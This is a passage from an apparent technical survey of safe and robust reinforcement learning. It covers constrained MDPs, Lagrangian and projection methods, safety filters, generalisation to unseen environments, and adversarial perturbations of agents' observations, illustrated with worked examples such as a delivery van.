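Suppose a delivery van can make each trip fast or slowly. A fast trip earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 40, while a slow trip earns 6 and has a cost of 10. The average cost per trip must not exceed 25. If the van drives fast on a fraction p of its trips, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is 10 + 30p. The average cost reaches the limit when p is one half, so the best permitted policy chooses fast or slow with equal probability before each trip and earns 8 on average.

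Driving fast every time would earn 10, which is more than the best permitted policy earns, but it would break the limit. Xu and colleagues call such a policy *tempting*. If there were no tempting policies, the agent could ignore cost and maximise reward, so safe reinforcement learning would not need its own methods.

### Averages, episodes and single steps

The van's best policy exceeds the limit on half its trips, because every fast trip has a cost of 40. The constrained MDP permits this because its limit applies to the average cost. An average is a sensible measure of tyre wear, where a low-cost trip makes up for a high-cost one, but a poor measure of collisions. Here are three invented patterns of cost, judged by three requirements.

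| Cost per trip | Average cost | Average at most 25? | At most 5% of trips above 25? | No trip above 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 or 40, equally often | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| 0 on 99 trips in 100, otherwise 2,000 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |

The pattern with the lowest average also contains by far the worst trip.

Xu and colleagues call the usual limit "trajectory-wise", but their formula constrains only the expected total cost, not the total in each episode as the name suggests. Their "state-wise" limit applies to the cost at every step. For the walking robot, a state-wise limit would forbid any stride that loads the gearbox beyond its breaking force. It would still allow hours of strides just below that force, so it is better at preventing sudden damage than gradual wear.

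A cost limit on every episode need not reduce the reward if the agent can track how much more cost the limit allows. Suppose that the van can change speed halfway through a trip, and that reward and cost build up evenly. Driving fast for the first half and slowly for the second then gives a reward of 8 and a cost of 25 every time. *Saute RL* (2022) lets the agent track the remaining amount by including it in the state. In that paper's training runs with a simulated car, one standard method had an average cost of 13.7 per episode, but a tenth of its episodes had a cost of about 48 or more.

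When the limit must also hold during training, it applies to every policy π₁, π₂, …, π_K that the learner tries. Even then, each policy usually has to meet the limit only on average. Xu and colleagues note that fewer papers address limits during training, or limits at every step, than limits on the final policy's average cost.

### Putting a price on cost

The most common way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn cost into a deduction from reward. The *Lagrangian* does this with a number λ ≥ 0, the *multiplier*, which acts as the price of one unit of cost:

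L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · [ J_C(π) − κ ]

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step, because λκ is constant. If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so its L is at least as high as its return. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best return achievable within the limit. The λ that minimises this maximum gives the tightest bound.

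For the van, L is 10 − 15λ when it always drives fast and 6 + 15λ when it always drives slowly. Raising λ lowers the first expression and raises the second. The larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, at λ = 4/30, or about 0.133. Both are then 8, the same as the reward from the best mixture.

The designer rarely knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm looks for it. It trains the policy at the current price, measures the cost, and updates

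λ ← max(0, λ + η · [ J_C(π) − κ ])

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

In the van example, the lowest bound equals the best permitted return. When the two differ, the difference is called the *duality gap*, and no multiplier gives a bound equal to the best permitted return. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that a constrained MDP has no gap, even though return is not a convex function of the policy. The proof uses the proportion of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are averages weighted by these proportions, and any weighted average of two policies' proportions is achieved by some policy. A graph of the best return against the cost limit therefore never gets steeper as the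 limit rises. For the van, part of that graph is a straight line from (10, 6) to (40, 10). Its slope, 4/30, is the multiplier, which is the extra return from one more unit of permitted cost.

The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit, as slow driving does. It also allows any policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small for a neural network that can closely approximate every policy, but they point out that most networks in use produce just the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent a coin toss between two very different speeds. Their algorithm also assumes a learner that comes close to maximising L for each weight on cost. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal without using an unsafe bridge. The gap vanished when they computed the best path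 exactly for every weight, and grew when they made the policy's description of the map coarser.

The result also requires one fixed set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two values. The duality gap is zero when the two values are equal and positive otherwise. A multiplier alone therefore cannot be relied on to find a policy that is both robust and safe.

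### The right price and the wrong policy

Knowing the right value of λ may not be enough to find the right policy. At λ = 4/30, fast driving, slow driving and every mixture of the two have the same L, so maximising L gives the agent no reason to choose an even split. At λ = 0.13, L is 8.05 for fast driving and 7.95 for slow, so the van always drives fast. At λ = 0.14, the values are 7.9 and 8.1, so it always drives slowly. An error of less than 0.01 in λ therefore moves the average cost from 25 to 40 or 10.

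The search for a price has the same problem. Suppose that λ starts at zero with η = 0.002, and that the agent finds the best policy for each price. The van drives fast, with an excess cost of 15, so the price rises by 0.03 a round until it reaches 0.15. The van then switches to slow driving, and the price drops to 0.12. From then on, the price alternates between 0.12, where the van drives fast, and 0.15, where it drives slowly. The cost averages 25 over these rounds, but when training stops, the engineer is left with either the fast policy or the slow one.

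Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this behaviour in a simple patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. The optimal policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. But if the weights on the two time requirements are fixed, the agent either spends as much time as possible at the base or stays in one region for ever, or else all policies score equally.

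Their solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training and to include them in the state. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement, and the trained policy adjusts its behaviour in response. They prove that the agent meets its requirements over the long run with probability one, and that its reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The van would alternate between fast and slow trips indefinitely. This correctly solves the constrained MDP, although half the trips would still have a cost of 40.

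### Steadying the multiplier

A real learner changes its policy gradually, so its cost swings rather than jumps. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings by treating the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The ordinary update adds up all past excesses, which engineers call *integral* control. Suppose the van's average cost has fallen from 40 to 30. This is still above the limit of 25, so the multiplier keeps rising even though the policy is already improving. By the time the cost reaches 25, the multiplier is too high, and the van becomes much too slow before the multiplier comes down again.

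PID control adds two terms. The *proportional* term depends on the present excess, so it shrinks as the cost falls from 40 to 30. The *derivative* term depends on how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues show mathematically that the proportional term damps the oscillation, but they leave a rigorous analysis of the combined method to later work. PID control does not bound how far any one policy can exceed the limit. Stooke and colleagues reported far fewer violations with PID control, but *Saute RL* found no significant difference from an ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

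Another remedy is an *augmented* Lagrangian, which also subtracts a multiple of the squared difference between cost and limit, so that the agent no longer prefers an extreme. If the van's objective subtracts 0.005 times that square, then with a slightly wrong Lagrange multiplier of 0.13 the best policy drives fast on 51 per cent of trips, for an average cost of 25.3. Without the extra term, the same error gave an average cost of 40.

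In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply a related penalty to individual actions. Their policies are diffusion models, which produce an action by removing noise in stages and can represent several distinct good actions. They trace much of the instability to poor cost estimates early in training, which distort updates to both the policy and the multiplier. A quadratic penalty smooths the objective, but the method still has to learn the cost estimates.

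### Limiting every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep the cost within the limit at every update instead of waiting for a penalty weight to converge. This is difficult because it requires predicting the cost of a policy that has never run. CPO makes the prediction using data from the current policy. For each state the agent visited, it estimates how much the new policy's choice of actions would raise or lower the cost, then adds the average change to the current policy's cost.

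This estimate ignores the fact that a new policy will visit different states, so it is accurate only for small changes. CPO therefore confines the new policy to a *trust region*, where its average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. Within that region, it picks the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost meets the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost then satisfies

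J_C(new policy) ≤ κ + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest estimated change in cost, in either direction, that the new policy's choice of actions would cause in any one state.

The extra term can be very large. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 140, so under a limit of 25 the cost is only guaranteed not to exceed 165. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep the cost within the limit itself, provided that the first policy does, but its steps may be too small to be practical. The algorithm used in practice lacks even the looser guarantee, because it uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and estimates them from samples. According to Xu and colleagues, the resulting errors can lead to poor compliance with the limit in practice.

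Projection methods improve reward and correct cost in separate steps. *CSPO* (2026) describes PCPO, the best-known of these methods, as first taking the best step for reward within a trust region, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy breaks the limit, the algorithm moves to the nearest policy that does not. Suppose the van drives fast on 45 per cent of trips. A reward step might take it to 60 per cent, with an average cost of 28, and the projection would bring it back to 50 per cent.

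The paper that introduced the method, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), measures "nearest" by either KL divergence or ordinary distance between parameters, and finds that the better measure depends on the task. Projection ensures that each update has a solution, which CPO's joint problem may not have. However, PCPO projects onto an approximation of the permitted set, using cost estimates that may be wrong for policies it has not tried. Xu and colleagues conclude that violations during training remain almost inevitable with projection methods.

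### Guarantees that need prior knowledge

With a multiplier, CPO or PCPO, the agent learns about danger from the costs it incurs. If the agent must be safe from its first step, the designer has to supply some knowledge beforehand, usually about how the system moves.

A *Lyapunov function* gives every state a number, which is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers the number, the system can never reach a state with a higher number than the one it started in. Suppose a balancing robot starts in a state with value 3 and every fall has a value above 5. The robot cannot fall as long as its policy keeps lowering the value. Xu and colleagues describe work by Berkenkamp and others that uses this principle to explore safely. The method assumes that small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in what happens next.

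A *control barrier function* measures how much room is left before a system can no longer be kept safe. Suppose a van is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres away, it can no longer avoid the wall. Distance alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the van is safe. A suitable barrier function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is 10 metres when the van is 50 metres away.

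The controller can require the value to shrink by no more than a fifth at each step, so a value of 10 can fall to 8 and then 6.4, but never below zero. If the policy proposes an action that would break this limit, the controller replaces it with the closest action that would not. The guarantee holds only if the van can brake at least as hard as the function assumes. On a wet road where the brakes achieve 4 instead of 5, the van needs 50 metres to stop, so at 45 metres the function gives a margin of 5 when a crash is already certain.

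A *shield* applies the same reasoning to any policy. To build one, a computer starts with the set of all states that are not failures. It removes each state in which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until none are left to remove. The remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for ever. At run time, the shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the set, and otherwise replaces it with one that meets this condition.

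*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses "shield" for checks built on a simplified model with finitely many states, and "safety filter" for checks that work on the original system, which is often continuous. Some filters look up a precomputed safety value, while others simulate the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre. A simpler kind, the safety layer, predicts one step ahead and corrects the action if necessary. Xu and colleagues caution that it suits only systems with fairly simple dynamics, because its guarantee depends on a precise prediction.

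### Does a safety filter reduce performance?

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not make an agent perform worse, though many researchers have assumed that it does, by restricting what the agent can try and interrupting its plans. They define safety as staying out of a set of failure states with probability one. If a *perfect* filter checks every action during training, the agent never fails, and any algorithm that would converge on an ordinary MDP also converges with the filter in place. The best policy learned this way, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

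A perfect filter overrides an action only if the action might take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. The filter therefore leaves every safe policy unchanged and corrects every other policy so that it becomes safe. Searching among filtered policies is then equivalent to searching among safe ones.

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* policy. An unsafe policy may still earn more reward, but the filter will stop the agent from following it. The safety guarantee is also lost if the filter is removed after training. Because the filter replaced dangerous actions during training, the policy may not have learned to stop proposing them.

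The assumption of a perfect filter is the hardest to satisfy. Oh and colleagues report that the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. Their simulated tasks have more than forty, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version relied on a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered agent. The other simulated each proposed action and a backup manoeuvre before allowing the action, and had no violations on either task. Its guarantee relied on the simulated car being safe once it has stopped, but an aircraft or a robot in mid-stride has no such resting state.

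Filters can also be too cautious. Cheng and colleagues point out that the largest safe set is usually unknown and that methods with hard limits tend to use a smaller one, which restricts exploration and lowers reward. The theorem does not cover this case, because a filter that blocks safe actions may block the best one.

Two further assumptions limit the theorem's use outside a simulator. The dynamics must not change, so a filter designed for dry roads loses its guarantee in the rain. There must also be a set of states that the agent can be certain of never leaving. If gusts have no maximum strength, every action carries a tiny chance of disaster, and no such set exists. The engineer then has to assume a maximum gust, which raises the same problem as choosing an uncertainty set for a robust MDP.

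### Hard limits and rare large costs

Several recent methods need no prebuilt filter but impose a stricter requirement than a low average cost. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the cost limit at zero. They accept positive limits on quantities such as battery use, but argue that any collision with a person is unacceptable. In their view, a positive limit on collisions confuses the safety requirement with a setting that engineers tune to make training work. A limit of zero on the average also applies to individual episodes. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that each episode has zero cost with probability one.

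CPO performs badly when the cost limit is zero. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it reduces cost as fast as possible, regardless of reward. Wagner and colleagues give an example that corresponds to a van learning to use a motorway. The van can drive recklessly there and incur a cost, or drive carefully and earn a reward at no cost. While the van is still sometimes reckless, the quickest way to reduce cost is to use the motorway less. CPO never increases the van's use of the motorway after that, so the van misses most of the reward for careful driving.

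SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction, such as 70 per cent, of the greatest possible reduction in cost, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. The van can then learn to drive carefully without first giving up the motorway. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version of the update converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version uses gradients and has a weaker guarantee, that a small enough step reduces cost and, if the two goals do not conflict locally, does not reduce reward. Neither guarantee makes the agent safe during training, which the paper assumes takes place in simulation.

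Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define safety as survival. Their main application is a simulated human body with 90 muscles. They argue that an overloaded joint is a sign that the gait is deteriorating, and that a budget of overloads would make little sense. Instead, each violation lowers the probability of survival, meaning the probability that the episode continues to count, and the constraint sets a minimum for this probability. If every overload multiplies it by 0.9, rewards after ten overloads count only 35 per cent as much.

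Survival and total cost agree when the accumulated cost follows a particular exponential pattern, but otherwise they can differ widely. A van that incurs no cost on 99 trips in 100 has a survival probability of at least 99 per cent, whether the cost of the remaining trip is 2,000 or two million. Milosevic and colleagues state that their method gives no hard guarantee for individual actions.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare, high-cost episodes that an average can hide. Estimating the chance of a rare event directly is unreliable, because the agent sees few examples and its policy keeps changing. SteinGate instead compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. The reference specifies what share of episodes should have zero cost, what share may reach the limit, and how the rest should be spread in between.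 The algorithm uses the mismatch to calculate an upper bound on risk. If the bound is within a set budget, the next update improves reward; otherwise, it only reduces cost.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that each update keeps the risk within the budget with high probability if the policy changes little and the algorithm gives the mismatch enough weight. In one simulated navigation task, 99 per cent of episodes late in training met the limit, compared with 26 per cent for CPO, but the return on those episodes was about half of CPO's.

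SteinGate's definition of risk is narrower than its motivation suggests. It counts any cost above the limit as equal to the limit, on the ground that every violation is equally unacceptable. It can restrict how often the van's cost exceeds 25, but it does not distinguish 26 from 2,000. The check also depends on disasters appearing in the data. Chemingui and colleagues tested batches of 8, 16 and 32 episodes, and even the largest has only about a 3 per cent chance of containing an event that happens once in a thousand episodes.

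## Generalisation in theory: acting in environments never seen in training

The guarantees for robustness and safety rely on information the designer supplies, such as an uncertainty set, a cost limit or the braking power of a van. A policy that has to generalise trains only on example environments and must then act in others without a description of them.

A *contextual MDP* represents all these environments in one model. Each episode has a *context* c, which is drawn at the start and stays fixed until the end. In Kirk and colleagues' definition, the context can affect the starting state, dynamics, observations and reward, but not the set of available actions. In a game that builds its levels from a random seed, c is the seed. For a walking robot, it might be the friction of the floor, and for a policy that recommends medical treatment, it might be the patient. The agent can observe some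 contexts but usually has to infer others, such as friction.

If J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c, the *generalisation gap* is

gap(π) = average of J(π, c) over training contexts − average of J(π, c) over test contexts

A policy with an average return of 9 on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a generalisation gap of 3. A small gap doesn't show that a policy is good, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and an easier set of test levels also shrinks the gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies mainly by their test return, with the gap as a supplement.

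### What can be new about an environment

In the mildest case, the test contexts are new samples from the training distribution. In the Procgen benchmark, for example, the agent usually trains on 200 levels of a game and is then scored on the full range of levels from the same generator. Test contexts can also come from a different distribution, as when a robot trained on floors with friction between 0.5 and 1 has to cross ice. Training on more floors in that range does not help with ice unless the two conditions share some structure.

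The distribution can also change over time, as when a floor wears smooth over several months. Wibowo and colleagues warn that an agent's success after a change between training and use does not show that it will succeed when conditions change during use. The contextual MDP does not cover such changes within an episode, because c has to stay fixed throughout the episode.

New combinations of familiar factors are also difficult. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and varies gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. The policy is therefore trained with a friction of 0.5 and with a gravity of 0.5, but never with both together. A robot's grip depends roughly on the product of the two, so it never falls below 0.5 in training but drops to 0.25 in the new combination, which checking each factor separately would miss.

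### How many training environments are enough?

If training and test contexts come from the same distribution, a moderate sample can be enough to estimate average returns. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a designer can measure exactly the return of each of a million policies in every sampled context. By a standard statistical bound, about 3,500 contexts are enough for every policy's sample average to be within 0.05 of its true average, with 95 per cent confidence. For a billion policies, the number rises only to about 4,900.

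Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, proved a result of the same form for a learning algorithm. The number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of the complexity of the policy class, and with 1/ε² for a tolerance of ε. Even with the logarithm, the simple bound would require more than four billion contexts for a large neural network with a million 32-bit parameters. With far fewer, the policy that scores best in training may have memorised the training levels. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a small training set typically produces such overfitting even when it comes from the test distribution.

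The result also covers only the policy that does best on average across levels. Suppose half of all levels require a left turn and half a right turn, and nothing in a level shows which. The best single policy succeeds in half the levels, even though each level has a policy that always succeeds. Ye and colleagues proved that for some families of environments, no policy can come close to the best return in every environment without first training there.

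### Uncertainty that training hides

Sequential decisions add a problem that ordinary image classification does not have. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map, which always identifies the right enclosure, or peek through windows until it sees otters, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. It learns to read every training map perfectly, so following the map earns more reward in training. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, peeking would work better in new zoos.

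The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one. Several possible environments are consistent with everything it has learned, and it cannot tell which one it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues model acting in unseen environments as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent does not see the full state. Each episode of their *epistemic POMDP* uses one MDP drawn from the agent's beliefs after training, and the agent does not see which one. They prove that if the agent's prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new environments therefore has to cope with hidden information, even if every environment is fully observed.

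Suppose a new level has two doors, and after training the agent believes door A is the right one with probability 0.6. It can keep trying until it opens the right door, up to 20 tries. If its beliefs are accurate, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy on an unfamiliar level | Right on first try | Right within five tries | Average wrong tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try A | 60% | 60% | 8 |
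| Choose at random each time | 50% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Choose A with probability 0.55 each time | 51% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Try A, then B | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |

The best policy is to remember which door failed and rule it out. An agent without memory does best by choosing each door with probability proportional to the *square root* of its belief in that door, which gives 0.55 for door A.

Training doesn't reward the agent for learning any of this, because once it has learned the right door in every training level, it never needs a second try. A standard algorithm looks for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and such a policy keeps repeating its mistake. Ghosh and colleagues observed this with an agent that had to label pictures of clothing and lost a point for each wrong guess. When its first guess was wrong, the agent repeated it, and it did worse on new pictures than a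 version that guessed at random after the first failure.

The right amount of randomness in a policy depends on how unsure the agent is, so adding randomness to every policy is not a general solution. An agent in a maze should follow the known route if the maze is familiar and explore if it is not. Sometimes the agent should do neither, and instead take an action that is not the best in any possible world. Suppose one lever earns 1 in world A and loses 2 in world B, and a second lever does the reverse. If the worlds are equally likely, pulling either lever loses 0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should leave both alone.

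Elimination also works only if the context stays fixed. If the right door were redrawn before every try, a failure would carry no information. Always trying A would then be the best policy and succeed within five tries 99 per cent of the time.

Later work has extended the argument. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses the epistemic POMDP for agents that learn from recorded data, and points out that exploring at test time can do harm. Trying the wrong dose of a medicine, for example, could hurt a patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply similar reasoning to language models that solve problems in steps. With four equally likely answers, a deterministic policy that ignores feedback succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that rules out failed answers always succeeds eventually. They prove that this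 advantage can grow exponentially with the depth of the search. However, the number of answers to rule out grows just as fast, and the proof assumes that the agent learns whether each attempt has succeeded.

### Similar environments can still be hard

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) showed that whether an agent can learn to handle many nearly identical environments depends on how small the differences between them are compared with the length of an episode.

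Suppose episodes last H steps, the total reward is at most 1, and two environments share their dynamics but differ in reward by at most ξ per step. Any policy's return then differs by at most ξH between them. With H = 50 and ξ = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.05, so a good policy for one environment is good for the other. With ξ = 0.02, which is 1/H, the bound equals the maximum total reward of 1, so it guarantees nothing.

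Malik and colleagues proved that learning can become exponentially hard at about that point. Their environments have the same dynamics and slightly different rewards. A single policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state, and an algorithm can solve any one of them quickly. But finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best can take on the order of min(|A|ᴴ, 2ᵈ) queries to a simulator, where |A| is the number of actions, H the number of steps, and d the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries.

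The proof uses a tree of decisions in which every sequence of actions is a separate route. Each environment has a good route that is easy to find, but that route does badly on average across the other environments. One route is good in every environment, but the algorithm can't identify it in advance, so it has to search through an exponential number of routes.

Practice in the test environment does not remove the difficulty. Malik and colleagues showed that an agent may need exponentially many training queries before it can solve a new environment faster than it would from scratch. Ye and colleagues found that for some families of environments, even knowing the exact distribution reduces the total reward lost over a long period of practice by at most a constant factor. This knowledge can help much more when practice is short.

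It also matters whether the agent can see the context. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) proved that when contexts are hidden, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of contexts. Learning becomes efficient if the agent finds out after each episode which context it was in. When the agent sees the context at the start of each episode, the regret bounds in *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) do not depend on the number of contexts, because a learned function carries knowledge from one context to another.

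These are worst-case results. They prove that some families of environments are hard, not that a robot's floors form such a family.

### Structure that removes the problem

Malik and colleagues restored efficient learning by requiring that one policy be nearly optimal in every environment from *every* state, not just from the start. To choose each action, their algorithm samples environments, estimates the best return still achievable after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest average. The stronger condition ensures that a single policy can then achieve those returns in all the environments. Otherwise, the algorithm could reach a state where a high return is possible in every environment but requires a different next action in each.

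The rewards may then differ by any amount, but the environments must share deterministic dynamics. The number of samples is still large, at about two million environments per step when H = 50 and the tolerance is 0.1. Malik and colleagues describe the result as several steps removed from practice.

Physical tasks often have a different kind of structure, in which a small change in friction or mass has a small effect. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses this structure to generalise from a single context. The method assumes that the rates at which rewards and dynamics change with the context are known, and uses them to approximate nearby environments. For a fixed policy, the error in predicted return is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training context, so doubling the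 distance quadruples the bound on the error.

This requires a known rate of change, which an engineer may have from the equations of motion but not from camera images. The theorem also limits the discount factor γ. If small differences in state neither grow nor shrink from step to step, and the policy's actions change as fast as its inputs, γ has to be below 0.5. Most practical work uses values closer to 0.99.

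*Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines *task-space complexity* as the smallest number of training contexts needed to cover the whole range of contexts. A training context covers another context if policies trained in it lose at most ε in performance when moved there.

Smoothness limits the number of separately trained policies needed, but often only very loosely. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and a change of 0.01 in the context shifts at most half a percentage point of transition probability. Cho and colleagues' bound then allows the return to change by 99, out of a maximum of 100. If contexts range from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 10, the bound would require about 500 policies, although the true number could be one. Cho and colleagues construct a case where the dynamics change as much as possible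 but the policy loses nothing, because it never visits the state where they change.

Distance between contexts can also be misleading because transfer may work in only one direction. In an example from Cho and colleagues, route A earns 10 in one context and 5 in another, while route B earns 0 and 8. An agent trained in the first context learns route A and loses 5 when moved, but one trained in the second learns route B and loses 8. If a loss of up to 6 is acceptable, only the first context is suitable for training. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is limited because it compares a policy's return only with what the same policy earned in training. A policy that earns 10 everywhere loses nothing, even if 90 was possible.

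### From the average context to the worst

A high average return guarantees little about contexts that rarely occur. If no return can exceed 1 and the average is 1 − ε, a context with probability p has a return of at least 1 − ε/p. For example, if there are five equally likely floors and the average is 0.98, the worst floor has a return of at least 0.9. But if there are a thousand, the policy could score zero on twenty of them and still average 0.98.

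The average gives a tighter bound on the return for a group of contexts than for a single one. In the same example, the worst tenth of floors must have an average return of at least 0.8. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) uses this kind of worst-case average as the training objective, applying CVaR to tasks instead of to single outcomes.

The guarantee can extend to every context if the return varies smoothly with the context, because contexts near a bad one then also have low returns, which lower the average. Suppose contexts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the return changes by at most 0.1 when the context changes by 0.01. An average of 0.99 then rules out any return below about 0.55. The guarantee weakens quickly as more factors vary, because a region of failure takes up a smaller share of all the combinations.

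None of this holds if losses can be arbitrarily large. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal in almost every environment and still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose an action earns 1 in 99 per cent of environments and loses 200 in the rest, while the only alternative earns 0. Always taking the first action is optimal in 99 per cent of environments but loses about 1 per step on average. Choosing between the two at random loses half as much.

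Rare contexts may also be missing from training. If a dangerous context has a probability of one in a thousand, a random sample of 200 training contexts has an 82 per cent chance of not including it. Neither the average nor the worst return in training would then reflect the danger.

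## Experiments with an adversary: false observations, disturbing forces and hostile opponents

An adversary searches for whatever makes the agent do badly, and uses the result of each attempt to improve the next. The test therefore doesn't depend on a rare and dangerous context turning up in a random sample.

Suppose a robot has 20 sensors, each reading slightly high or slightly low, and it falls only if all 20 err in one particular pattern. Random errors produce that pattern about once in a million tries. If each error that matches the pattern makes the robot a little less steady, an adversary can flip one error at a time, keep the flips that make the robot less steady, and cause a fall in about 20 tries.

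Sampling and searching support different conclusions. If 1,000 random trials produce no fall, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the robot falls in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of trials under the same conditions. A single fall found by a search proves that the policy has a weakness, but not how often that weakness would matter. A search that finds no falls is only weak evidence that the policy is robust, because a better search might find one.

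### False observations

Researchers first showed in 2017 that tiny changes to an image could mislead game-playing agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that had been trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games. Each agent took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. The attack changed each number by at most 0.001, in whichever direction made the agent's preferred action look worse. In many cases the agent lost at least half its score. The change was too small to register in an ordinary 8-bit image, where brightness changes in steps of about 0.004.

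Such small changes can matter because a network adds up its inputs. If all 28,224 inputs had weights of the same size, changes that all pushed the output the same way would have 168 times the typical effect of changes in random directions, which mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) also found deliberate changes to be an order of magnitude more effective than random noise.

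*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this problem as a *state-adversarial MDP*, which adds an adversary ν to an ordinary MDP. In state s, the adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within some margin of the true ones. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on that action and the true state.

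For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the best policy is harder. The paper gives an example with three states and two actions, where one action in each state earns 1 and the other earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always picks the right action earns 100. If the adversary can show any state as any other, it can make that agent choose wrongly every time and earn nothing. An agent that tosses a coin earns 50 with or without the adversary. Randomness can therefore help, and the paper proves that sometimes no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state.

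Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack can reduce the agent's value by at most

α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),  where α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward)

and D is the total variation between the agent's choices in the true state and in the false one. An agent that acts almost the same on slightly different readings therefore cannot lose much. The bound is very loose, however. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while no loss can exceed 100. The bound is informative only if false readings shift less than about half a percentage point of probability between actions.

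Its main use is to justify a *smoothness penalty*. For each state visited in training, the algorithm searches for the permitted false reading that would change the agent's action most, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the training objective. On a simulated humanoid, an agent trained with the standard algorithm PPO scored 5,271 when undisturbed and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, it scored 6,624 when undisturbed and 6,074 under the strongest attack. Training on falsified observations, the more obvious defence, worked badly. A one-legged hopper trained under attack half the time scored only 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 after standard training.

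### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

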